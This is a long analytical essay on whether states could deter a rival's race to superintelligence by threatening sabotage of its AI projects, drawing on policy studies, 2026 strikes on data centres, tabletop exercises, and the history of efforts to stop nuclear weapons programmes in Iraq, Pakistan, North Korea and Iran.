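AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on the second of the seven conditions, monitoring. Satellites and customs records can reveal data centres and chip shipments, but not better training methods. A state that judged its rival by counting chips would therefore have missed the progress behind R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 had cost far less to develop than its American competitors, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

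A state could respond to a false alarm or miss a real threat. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might overlook a new model design and do nothing until it was too late. If progress suddenly sped up, a state would have little time to correct either mistake. Rivals of the United States would also have many places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at several sites.

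Spying both eases the problem and makes it worse. A spy who can report on a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too, so governments have good reason to treat monitoring as theft. They also have reason to spread false reports that their programmes are behind. Each side may then strike first because it fears that the other is about to attack based on bad information.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept Jason Ross Arnold's argument that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict. They make the same concession to *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary that warned of premature attacks. But they blame these dangers on the race to superintelligence, and think agreed escalation ladders and inspections would reduce them. They suggest that without such measures, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer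 preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

This reply is partly convincing, because governments would spy on one another's AI projects under any policy. But a false alarm does more harm when officials have sabotage plans ready and regard using them as normal. MAIM therefore has to improve the quality of information enough to offset officials' greater readiness to act on it.

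Delaney thinks China's chance of noticing an American breakthrough in time depends on how fast AI progresses. A sudden leap could catch China unprepared. If progress stayed slow, China could keep up, and the United States would never gain a lead worth attacking. A transition between these extremes, lasting months to years, would probably give China time to respond.

Noticing the work is easier than judging its importance, however. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese intelligence could therefore have accurate information about an American project and still misjudge what the project was about to achieve.

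### What sabotage can destroy

Abecassis doubts that any form of sabotage could reliably stop a large project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Attacks that damage hardware rarely reach all of it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI chips are of different makes and belong to different organisations, and an owner who detects an attack can switch off the power. Missile strikes would also rarely reach all the hardware.

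Hendrycks and Khoja stress that AI projects are exposed to sabotage. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all of this would slow its developer down. This is good evidence that sabotage would be easy to begin. It doesn't resolve Abecassis's doubts about whether sabotage could end a project, since a project that is easy to damage can still be hard to stop.

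A war in 2026 provided some direct evidence about physical attacks on data centres. Three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones attacked Amazon-owned data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) describes this as the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. The strikes and resulting fires damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) explains that such sites are protected against intruders but not against drones and missiles.

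In a similar attack on March 11, an apparently American or Israeli missile hit a Tehran data centre belonging to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah, according to press reports cited by Georgia Tech. Iranian state media also claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on April 2.

So states will attack commercial computing in wartime, and cheap weapons can damage it. But the Amazon sites served ordinary cloud customers across the Middle East, and cloud companies can often move such work to another region. A frontier training run is harder to move because it needs many thousands of chips working together. The delay to an AI project would depend on how many chips survived and how quickly the owner could replace the rest. Damage to walls and power lines is a poor guide to either. All of these attacks took place during an existing war, so they are weak evidence that a state would start a war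 to stop an AI project.

The attacks may also make developers more careful about where they build. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) examines which AI work can safely go to which countries. If a company responds by keeping its most valuable training at home, an attacker would have to bomb a great power's territory instead of a site in the Gulf, which would be much more dangerous for the attacker.

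### Sabotage in tabletop exercises

Analysts have also studied sabotage through tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, choose their moves in turn, and learn the results from a facilitator. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI, and its facilitators have drawn lessons from 43 games held over four years. The *AI 2027* team ran about 25 exercises while writing its fictional scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI automates AI research.

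Abecassis reports a common pattern from both games, in which the American and Chinese players covertly sabotage each other's AI projects and both projects continue more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which unrestricted spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development, though he acknowledges that the sample is limited. If both sides slow down by a similar amount, neither gains on the other or has a new reason to stop.

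RAND's centre for the geopolitics of AGI has examined a different emergency, in which AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run critical infrastructure. That scenario concerns the loss of control that MAIM is partly meant to prevent, but it is less relevant to whether one state can deter another.

Games like these can reveal possibilities that a planner might miss, such as steady mutual sabotage, which differs from both the peaceful balance that MAIM's advocates hope for and the war that its critics fear. But how often an outcome occurs in the games is a poor estimate of how likely it is in reality. A facilitator who believes that cyberattacks only delay training will rule that way each time, so running twenty more games would not test that belief. Players also risk nothing, so someone playing China's president may be bolder than a real leader, who would fear for his family when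 ordering a missile strike. Or the player may hold back because the game has no domestic rivals pressing him to act.

The 43 games share designers, rules and assumptions about how AI progresses, so they can't be treated as independent trials. Changing the rules between runs would be more informative. For example, if sabotage failed to stop the race even when the rules let it destroy most of a rival's chips, the cause would be the players' motives rather than weak weapons.

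### Why delay may be too weak a threat

Abecassis thinks MAIM's major problem is that it lacks clear red lines that states can monitor. He also doubts that MAIM meets the sixth condition, that the threatened harm must outweigh the gain. If the winner may dominate the world permanently, sabotage that only delays a project is a very small threat, because the target still expects the same gain, only later and at greater expense.

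Delay hurts a state in a close race. Suppose one country is three years from superintelligence and its rival is four. Two years of sabotage would give the rival the lead, and fear of that might make the first country negotiate. But if the rival had stopped its own project, as MAIM is meant to encourage, the first country would finish in five years and still have no competitor. The threat of delay is therefore weakest when the state making it has stopped its own development.

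Denial would be strong enough to deter if it made failure nearly certain. In the worked example, an actor that feared its rival held back only once its own chance of success fell below about 8 percent. Nothing in the tabletop games or in the Gulf suggests that sabotage could reduce a great power's chances that far if that power kept rebuilding.

Rehman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the target's side. A state loses about as much by halting its programme under threat as by ignoring the threat and having the programme sabotaged, so it has little reason to stop voluntarily. Stopping saves the money and effort that the sabotage would have wasted, but this saving is trivial compared with world dominance, so even a modest chance that the sabotage will fail favours continuing.

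Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that races regardless. If states threatened sabotage mainly in response to a recursion, the rival might choose a slower and safer way to improve its AI. Even if no one attacked, it would also have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. A rival that hardened its projects and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions, and other states could then justifiably consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps".

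The first two of these benefits are real, but they are closer to steering and cost imposition than to deterrence. The last supports Abecassis's prediction that if damage to AI projects is too weak a threat, the deterring state will have to threaten assets unconnected with AI, or war in general. That would replace deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment, which carries a greater risk of escalation. Much of Hendrycks and Khoja's case depends on their belief that a state would not pursue dominance whatever the consequences if it expected such a response.

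Abecassis acknowledges that leaders often dislike risk, which could make threats of sabotage more effective. A government might decline a gamble that looked worthwhile on average if it would probably waste an enormous investment or start a war. Uncertainty about superintelligence could strengthen that caution, but it could also lead governments to assume the worst about a rival and act first, especially as neither the United States nor China seems willing to accept an inferior position.

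He proposes drawing red lines much earlier, around advanced chip factories or the concentration of computing power that frontier training needs. Inspectors could monitor those more easily, and a state caught breaking the rules would still be far from its goal. Earlier red lines would also delay some of AI's benefits. He also asks why, if states already have the motives that MAIM attributes to them, nobody yet seems to sabotage AI projects to stop AI progress, beyond imposing export controls.

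### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Another weakness of MAIM is that a rival can deter the sabotage itself. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

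Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could make China more hesitant to sabotage its AI projects. It would promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its data centres and hide the state of its research so that China could not tell where or when to strike. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreement on red lines and escalation ladders. It would also preserve the option of outright American victory, which some in Washington may not want to give up.

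Current norms also favour the developer, because governments see AI training as normal business and missile attacks on data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They reject the charge by Rehman and colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", arguing that disrupting a bid for total dominance is self-defence because the bid itself is an act of aggression.

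The nuclear example shows that norms can change, but leaders took nuclear deterrence seriously only after two bombs had destroyed Japanese cities. If superintelligence does give its first owner permanent control, a comparable demonstration would come too late for rivals to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is stronger for the less escalatory actions. Intelligence agencies already spy on rival technology, and military cyber units routinely prepare attacks on it. Neither activity depends on a government believing in superintelligence. A missile strike would require leaders to believe in it firmly enough to risk a war.

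### Whether the prize is decisive

Both the temptation to race and the willingness to sabotage depend on how much power superintelligence would bring. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a large gap between states will open. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States, and they thought it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Even a state that fell behind could probably protect enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

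By the spring of 2026, *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, put the gap at two to three months and argued that no single threshold in AI gives a decisive advantage. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise compares the competition to a marathon, in which spreading AI through the economy matters more than reaching AGI first.

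A gap of months may matter more than it seems, though. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state which automated AI research could scale it up so fast that a small lead became overwhelming. If AI improved as much in a month as it now does in several years, being three months behind would be disastrous. No one has observed such an acceleration from start to finish, so the recent closeness of the race doesn't show whether a small lead would stay small.

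A smaller advantage from winning the AI race would have mixed effects on MAIM. A state would be easier to deter from racing, but its rival would also have less reason to risk war over the project, so the rival's threats would be harder to believe.

Delaney puts rough numbers on the whole argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

| Claim | His credence |
|---|---|
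| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70 percent |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60 percent |
| If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk world war | About 60 percent |

Multiplying the three figures gives about 25 percent. If each were ten points lower, the result would be 15 percent, and if each were ten points higher, 39 percent. The figures are one analyst's judgements, but stating them separately lets readers identify which ones they dispute.

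The second claim also leaves out the best outcome for MAIM, in which the United States slows down because it fears sabotage and China never needs to attack. The claim would then be false even though deterrence had worked. Delaney recognises that Washington might choose not to race for this reason. His total may therefore understate the chance that MAIM restrains a superpower, though it is a fair estimate of the chance that actual sabotage does.

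### The CNAS study and the Chinese response

In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), brought the idea of intervening against a rival's project to a wider public. The study, led by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at CNAS, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines what the United States and China would do. It covers four phases, from both states pursuing AGI to both having it, and warns that the boundaries between phases may blur if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived.

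Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it guides Silicon Valley's, and may never do so. He also doubts that building AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which might sometimes be unworkable. Both points make MAIM less likely to arise by itself, since it depends on governments expecting AGI to decide their fate.

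The study recommends that the United States hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might act to stop China from developing AGI. It also advises preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first, tracking the inputs to AGI, and opening diplomatic channels with China. Press coverage was more dramatic. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented bombing as Stokes's suggestion, but in the passages it quotes, he calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option and thinks that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he said at an online event that the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should examine scenarios for disrupting Chinese efforts.

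Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, responded with an opinion piece that called talk of striking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that the study's ideas could become official policy, and that the global digital order would collapse once any country could label another's computers or power grids a strategic threat. The piece was not a Chinese government statement, but it described preparation for strikes as the latest stage of American efforts to contain Chinese technology, and gave no sign of accepting that sabotage might be self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja need rivals to accept at least some of the self-defence argument if red lines are to calm both sides.

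### Resilience and reassurance

Two of the RAND analysts who criticised MAIM have since worked on alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States deter conflict by making its AI ecosystem more resilient, an idea based on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

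Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which depends on projects staying vulnerable. A state that can survive sabotage has less reason to strike first out of fear, and its rival gains less from attacking. But a resilient state is also harder to stop if it decides to race. Whether resilience or vulnerability is better depends on whether the main danger is a panicked attack or a deliberate bid for dominance. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers on the race's risks to stability, predicts that the race between the two powers will intensify as AGI approaches, which would make both dangers worse.

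Assurance requires the two governments to talk. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, as CNAS notes, instructed their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. After another summit in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

An incident channel could make some of the mistakes described above less likely. If a training run failed suspiciously, officials could ask about it before retaliating. Each side could also explain which kinds of project it would find threatening. But a government planning a secret project would give the same assurances as an honest one, so each side would still need a way to verify the other's assurances.

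The terms on offer also affect how much reassurance talks can give. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. This fits the moratorium model's result that a laggard is harder to persuade to pause than a leader. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring China to a mutual agreement. If he is right about Beijing, this threat could work against the agreement unless Washington makes clear that accepting the deal would end the threat and would not keep China permanently behind the United States.

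## The record of states that sought nuclear weapons against opposition

No government is known to have attacked another's AI project to stop AI progress, so the closest historical evidence comes from nuclear weapons. Since the 1940s, several states have defied stronger powers to seek a nuclear weapon, and those powers have responded with export controls, sanctions, sabotage and air strikes. Some of these states gave up, others tried for decades without building one, and Pakistan and North Korea succeeded.

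Fear of a particular enemy made forgoing nuclear weapons unattractive to most of these governments. A similar fear would make forgoing superintelligence unattractive to a great power that expected its rival to build it first.

### Why sanctions look worse than they are

Countries that the United States has punished for running nuclear weapons programmes have usually continued them. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the threat of American sanctions credible. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) found that sanctions since then had failed to halt programmes already under way, but that the threat of them had deterred other states from starting. He used a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set he compiled of American nonproliferation sanctions, and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

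The deterred states were mainly those that relied on the United States for trade and protection, and so had the most to lose. Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*.

Statisticians call this problem a selection effect, because the observable cases are not a fair sample of all cases. Suppose 20 states want nuclear weapons. Sixteen depend heavily on the United States and four are isolated. With no threat of sanctions, all 20 start a programme. If the threat is credible, 15 of the dependent states never start one. The sixteenth assumes that the United States is bluffing, starts anyway, and stops when the sanctions arrive. The four isolated states start and continue.

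The policy has stopped 16 of the 20 states, or 80 percent. Fifteen believed the threat, and one stopped after Washington imposed sanctions. Counting only the five states that were sanctioned gives a success rate of 20 percent. If the sixteenth state had also believed the threat, that rate would fall to zero out of four, although the policy would be working slightly better. The states that stop before sanctions are imposed resemble the buyers near the adoption margin in Sytsma's model, and those that remain are the determined actors.

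But the same reasoning could be used to excuse almost any failed policy. If 15 of the states had never wanted a bomb, the threat would have deterred nobody, and the observer would still see the same five programmes. Miller addresses this by comparing states that depended on the United States with states that did not, before and after the threat became credible. This is much better than counting imposed sanctions, but other things changed in the same decade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls a few years later. Critics in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, think Miller neglects these controls and the Soviet Union's role.

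South Korea and Taiwan both started nuclear weapons programmes and gave them up under American pressure. They had begun before the threat of sanctions was fully credible, and each relied on the United States to defend it against a neighbouring enemy. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), compares Taiwan with Pakistan to identify when a threat of sanctions can stop a programme that is already running. Dependence seems to be a large part of the answer, since losing American protection would have left Taiwan in far more danger than lacking a bomb did.

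Civil nuclear power can increase that dependence. Miller finds in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that states with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. Their power stations attract monitoring that can also expose military work, and sanctions hurt these states more.

### What air strikes have achieved

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011), the best-known study of military attacks on nuclear facilities, examines 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's programme. Raids during wars between states were less effective, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important buildings were.

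Sixteen attacks are too few for much statistical analysis, so the result depends on case-by-case judgments of how soon the target would otherwise have had a bomb. The encouraging half of the result rests on even fewer cases. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, a 2012 article for a general audience, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Historians still argue about whether the raid on Iraq caused any delay.

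Both targets had concentrated their work in one place. Iraq also depended on France, which refused to help it rebuild. Fuhrmann and Kreps warned that neither was true of Iran, which had spread out its facilities and had the engineers to rebuild them.

They also noticed that strikes have delayed a programme when carried out long before the target was close to a weapon, which is also when international law offers the least justification for them and other countries are most likely to object. Abecassis's proposal to draw red lines for AI around chip factories, well before anyone has built a dangerous system, would face the same objection if states used force to enforce those lines.

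In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), a Belfer Center policy brief, the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state's reaction to an attack also depends on how advanced its programme is. A state with only a small research effort may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and has officials and scientists whose careers depend on doing so. An attack may lead such a state to build a weapon when it had previously only maintained the ability to build one. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to support much more.

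### Iraq after the Osirak strike

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it started operating. The raid lasted less than two minutes and Israel lost nobody. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak later estimated that it had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years.

Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that Israel's raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor had little progress toward a bomb to delay. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Estimates of how much it could have made in a year ranged from the CIA's one kilogram to Israel's eight. Shortly after the raid, the US Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make a single bomb, even if it had evaded every inspection. French technicians also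 worked at the site continuously, and Reiter thinks that they would have noticed any diversion and that France would then have stopped supplying fuel.

The case is famous mainly for what Iraq did next. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. In a passage that the New Statesman quotes, she dates the new organisation, with its own staff and ample money, to September 1981, three months after the raid. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein increased both the number of scientists and the funding tenfold. The programme was badly run, yet Braut-Hegghammer concludes that within a decade Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

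Whether the raid succeeded depends on what Iraq would have done without it. Reiter reports that in December 1979, eighteen months before the attack, Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. If that order was serious, the raid slowed a weapons project that was at an early stage. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that no such programme existed, the raid gave Iraq a reason to begin one. Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer agree that the work was larger after the raid and harder for outsiders to see. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), which draws on declassified American documents, adds that the raid and the war with Iran ended Iraq's cooperation with European nuclear firms.

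Israel therefore lost very little at first and gained an uncertain delay, but its opponent became more determined. The Iraqi programme ended only because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990. The coalition that drove him out bombed many of his nuclear sites, and inspectors then found and dismantled what the bombing had missed. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2004), a master's thesis on the raid as a model for later ones, concludes that the raid gained time but that the same benefit would not be available again, because other governments learned not to house a whole programme in one building.

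### Pakistan

Pakistan began its weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war with India, and sped it up after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. It first hoped to use plutonium and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American pressure helped persuade France to withdraw in 1978. Pakistan's first reactor for producing weapons plutonium did not start up until 1998, so the pressure probably delayed that route by many years.

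Pakistan, however, could also pursue a bomb through uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch company in the European uranium enrichment industry, came home in the mid-1970s. He brought designs for centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the type of uranium needed for a bomb, and he knew who sold the parts. Blocking Pakistan's plutonium route therefore shifted its effort to uranium. By the mid-1980s it had, or nearly had, enough enriched uranium for a weapon, and in May 1998, after further Indian nuclear tests, it carried out its own.

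The United States punished Pakistan inconsistently. It cut off aid in April 1979 under its new laws. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States then needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration offered Pakistan a six-year aid package worth $3.2 billion. Each year from 1985 to 1989, the president certified that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. President Bush declined to certify this in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, and Pakistan lost more than half a billion dollars a year in aid.

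By then the bomb was almost finished. In the earlier inequality, the penalty was large but its probability was low for the ten years that mattered most, because the country that was supposed to impose it had a higher priority. An AI sanctions regime could fail in the same way if the offender were also an important ally or customer.

Even steady sanctions might not have stopped Pakistan's programme. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who later launched it as the country's leader, said in the 1960s that Pakistanis would match an Indian bomb even if they had to eat grass. Pakistan depended on American aid but did not trust the United States to protect it from India, whereas Taiwan had no other protector against China.

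### North Korea

In 1994 North Korea came close to war with the United States over its plutonium production. The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor site at Yongbyon. American commanders estimated that a full-scale war in Korea would kill or wound about 52,000 American troops and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days. North Korea had no usable nuclear weapon at the time, but its artillery within range of Seoul was enough to deter the strike.

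The two governments instead made a deal called the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium production under inspection and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, it received about 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and a promise of two power reactors, which were never finished. The freeze lasted about eight years and prevented the production of far more plutonium than any recorded air strike. Braut-Hegghammer cites it in a policy brief as evidence that engagement is more productive than isolation.

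The agreement didn't stop North Korea from secretly acquiring centrifuge technology with Khan's help, and it collapsed in late 2002 after American officials confronted North Korea about this. Within months, North Korea had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted the reactor. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

In 2017, the United Nations tightened its sanctions to ban most of North Korea's exports. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 3.5 percent that year and 4.1 percent the next. North Korea still kept its weapons, and carried out its sixth and largest nuclear test in September 2017. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that it had around 50 warheads.

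The United States also tried to sabotage North Korea's nuclear programme in about 2010 with a computer worm related to Stuxnet, but could not reach the isolated computers that ran the programme, according to a 2015 news report based on intelligence sources.

North Korea is the kind of country Miller expects to end up sanctioned, since it traded little with the United States and had no American protection to lose. Its success in building nuclear weapons is still remarkable for such a poor state. Miller and Vipin Narang have written about why most theories of international relations failed to account for it, as ISSF notes.

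### Iran from Stuxnet to late 2026

Opponents of Iran's nuclear program have tried nearly every available means of stopping it, including sabotage. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Most analysts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted making it. David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated in 2010 that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed at the plant.

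Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme differ widely. Ralph Langner, a German security specialist who analysed the code, said in 2010 that it had set Iran back by two years. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that the Obama administration internally estimated the delay at 18 months to two years, although some experts inside and outside government doubted this. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), examined inspectors' published figures and found no clear setback. Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew while Stuxnet was supposedly active, and she thought the worm's discovery had probably made Iran more careful about security.

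These estimates partly measure different things. The number of centrifuges operating at Natanz fell from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to about 3,800 in early 2010, but the remaining machines worked better and the total output of enriched uranium kept rising. The two-year estimate is right only if Iran would have run many more machines successfully without the worm. That is possible, but the design was old and unreliable, and the machines often broke down on their own. A delay of several months to a year seems easier to defend, and nobody has shown that Stuxnet changed Iran's intentions.

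In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton concluded that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. But she also judged that each side valued the outcome at about a hundred times what it spent, so cost probably had little influence on either. The formal models predict the same for a determined actor, and the prediction applies equally to a determined saboteur.

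Sanctions had a larger effect when they were combined with an offer. From 2011 to 2013, American and European measures roughly halved Iran's oil exports, but Iran still installed thousands more centrifuges, bringing its total to about 19,000. In 2015 it agreed to cut that number by two-thirds and accept close inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions and permission to keep enriching uranium on a small scale. American officials calculated that the deal increased the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, before it could be fully tested. Iran expanded its programme again and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent used in weapons.

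Israel, joined later by the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day war in June 2025. American intelligence estimated that Iran could have built a bomb within three to six months before the strikes and within about nine to twelve months afterwards, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), which relays a news agency report based on three unnamed sources. President Trump, by contrast, said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. The estimate had not changed by May 2026, more than two months into a second and much larger war that began on 28 February, so the two bombing campaigns together had added about six months.

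That figure describes how long Iran would need if it tried, and does not imply that it is trying. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that sixteen months after the first strikes, Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that his agency had seen no work to repair or rebuild any damaged site. Iran may have decided against rebuilding, may fear more bombs if it does, or may be working somewhere else. In an earlier interview quoted by CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*, Grossi called the strikes devastating and thought they had delayed Iran considerably, but added that a country with a certain level of knowledge can rebuild its capabilities.

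Lost information was one drawback of the attacks that caused this delay. Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, and in November 2026 they still could not enter the bombed ones. They could not account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. They have also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

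The second war has also drained American weapons stocks and political support, and six months after it began, Iran was still disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that American intelligence analysts did not expect further strikes to soften Iran's position. In November, Iran made any inspection of the damaged sites conditional on a final end to the war and other terms of its own.

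The strikes might still deter others. The American strategist Matthew Kroenig wrote after the 2025 attack that leaders everywhere must now expect a confrontation with the Pentagon if they start an illegal weapons programme. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* disputes his argument. CNAS's *What's Making Some Countries Daydream About Nukes Again?* (2025) raised the opposite concern, noting that most of the countries likely to consider a bomb are American allies and partners. The selection effect makes this hard to settle because, if Kroenig is right, the deterred states will never start programmes that could be counted.

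In Iraq, Pakistan and North Korea, the government turned to enriched uranium after opponents closed or slowed its plutonium route. When a determined actor has two routes to its goal, blocking the better one sets it back only by the difference between them. Whether a second route exists depends largely on how widely the necessary skills have spread.

### Whether know-how spreads or dies out

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that controls on technology have already lost most of their effect. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department, examined how twenty countries developed centrifuges, along with once-secret British and American studies. He concludes that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that exporters can control. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that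 fourteen countries developed centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources. Kemp thinks access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s.

Enrichment plants have become much smaller. In an article excerpted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Kemp writes that the wartime plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, and in 2014 might have cost as little as $20 million. Such a plant is also very hard to detect. The technology needed for a bomb had hardly changed for decades, while the industrial skill of ordinary countries kept rising toward the level it required.

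Kemp argues that controls would not have stopped the programmes that succeeded, as MIT News' *3 questions* puts it, and that governments should therefore work more on why states want weapons. He does not claim that controls never slowed anyone. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, agreed in LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that Kemp's idea deserved serious debate but doubted that one article would settle a question that had divided American experts since 1945.

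By contrast, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle or how to tell that an experiment is going wrong. They interviewed dozens of current and retired weapons designers, mostly from the American laboratories, who said their work depended heavily on judgement that takes years to acquire. If so, a blueprint isn't enough to build a weapon, and the skill could disappear if a generation of designers retired without training successors. Nuclear weapons might then be partly "uninvented", although anyone determined enough could invent them again.

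Their historical evidence comes from the early nuclear powers. The Manhattan Project took about three years to produce a bomb. The Soviet Union took four years after the war, although a spy, Klaus Fuchs, had given it a detailed description of the American design. Britain took more than five, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. If written information were all that mattered, the Soviet Union and Britain should have been much faster than the United States.

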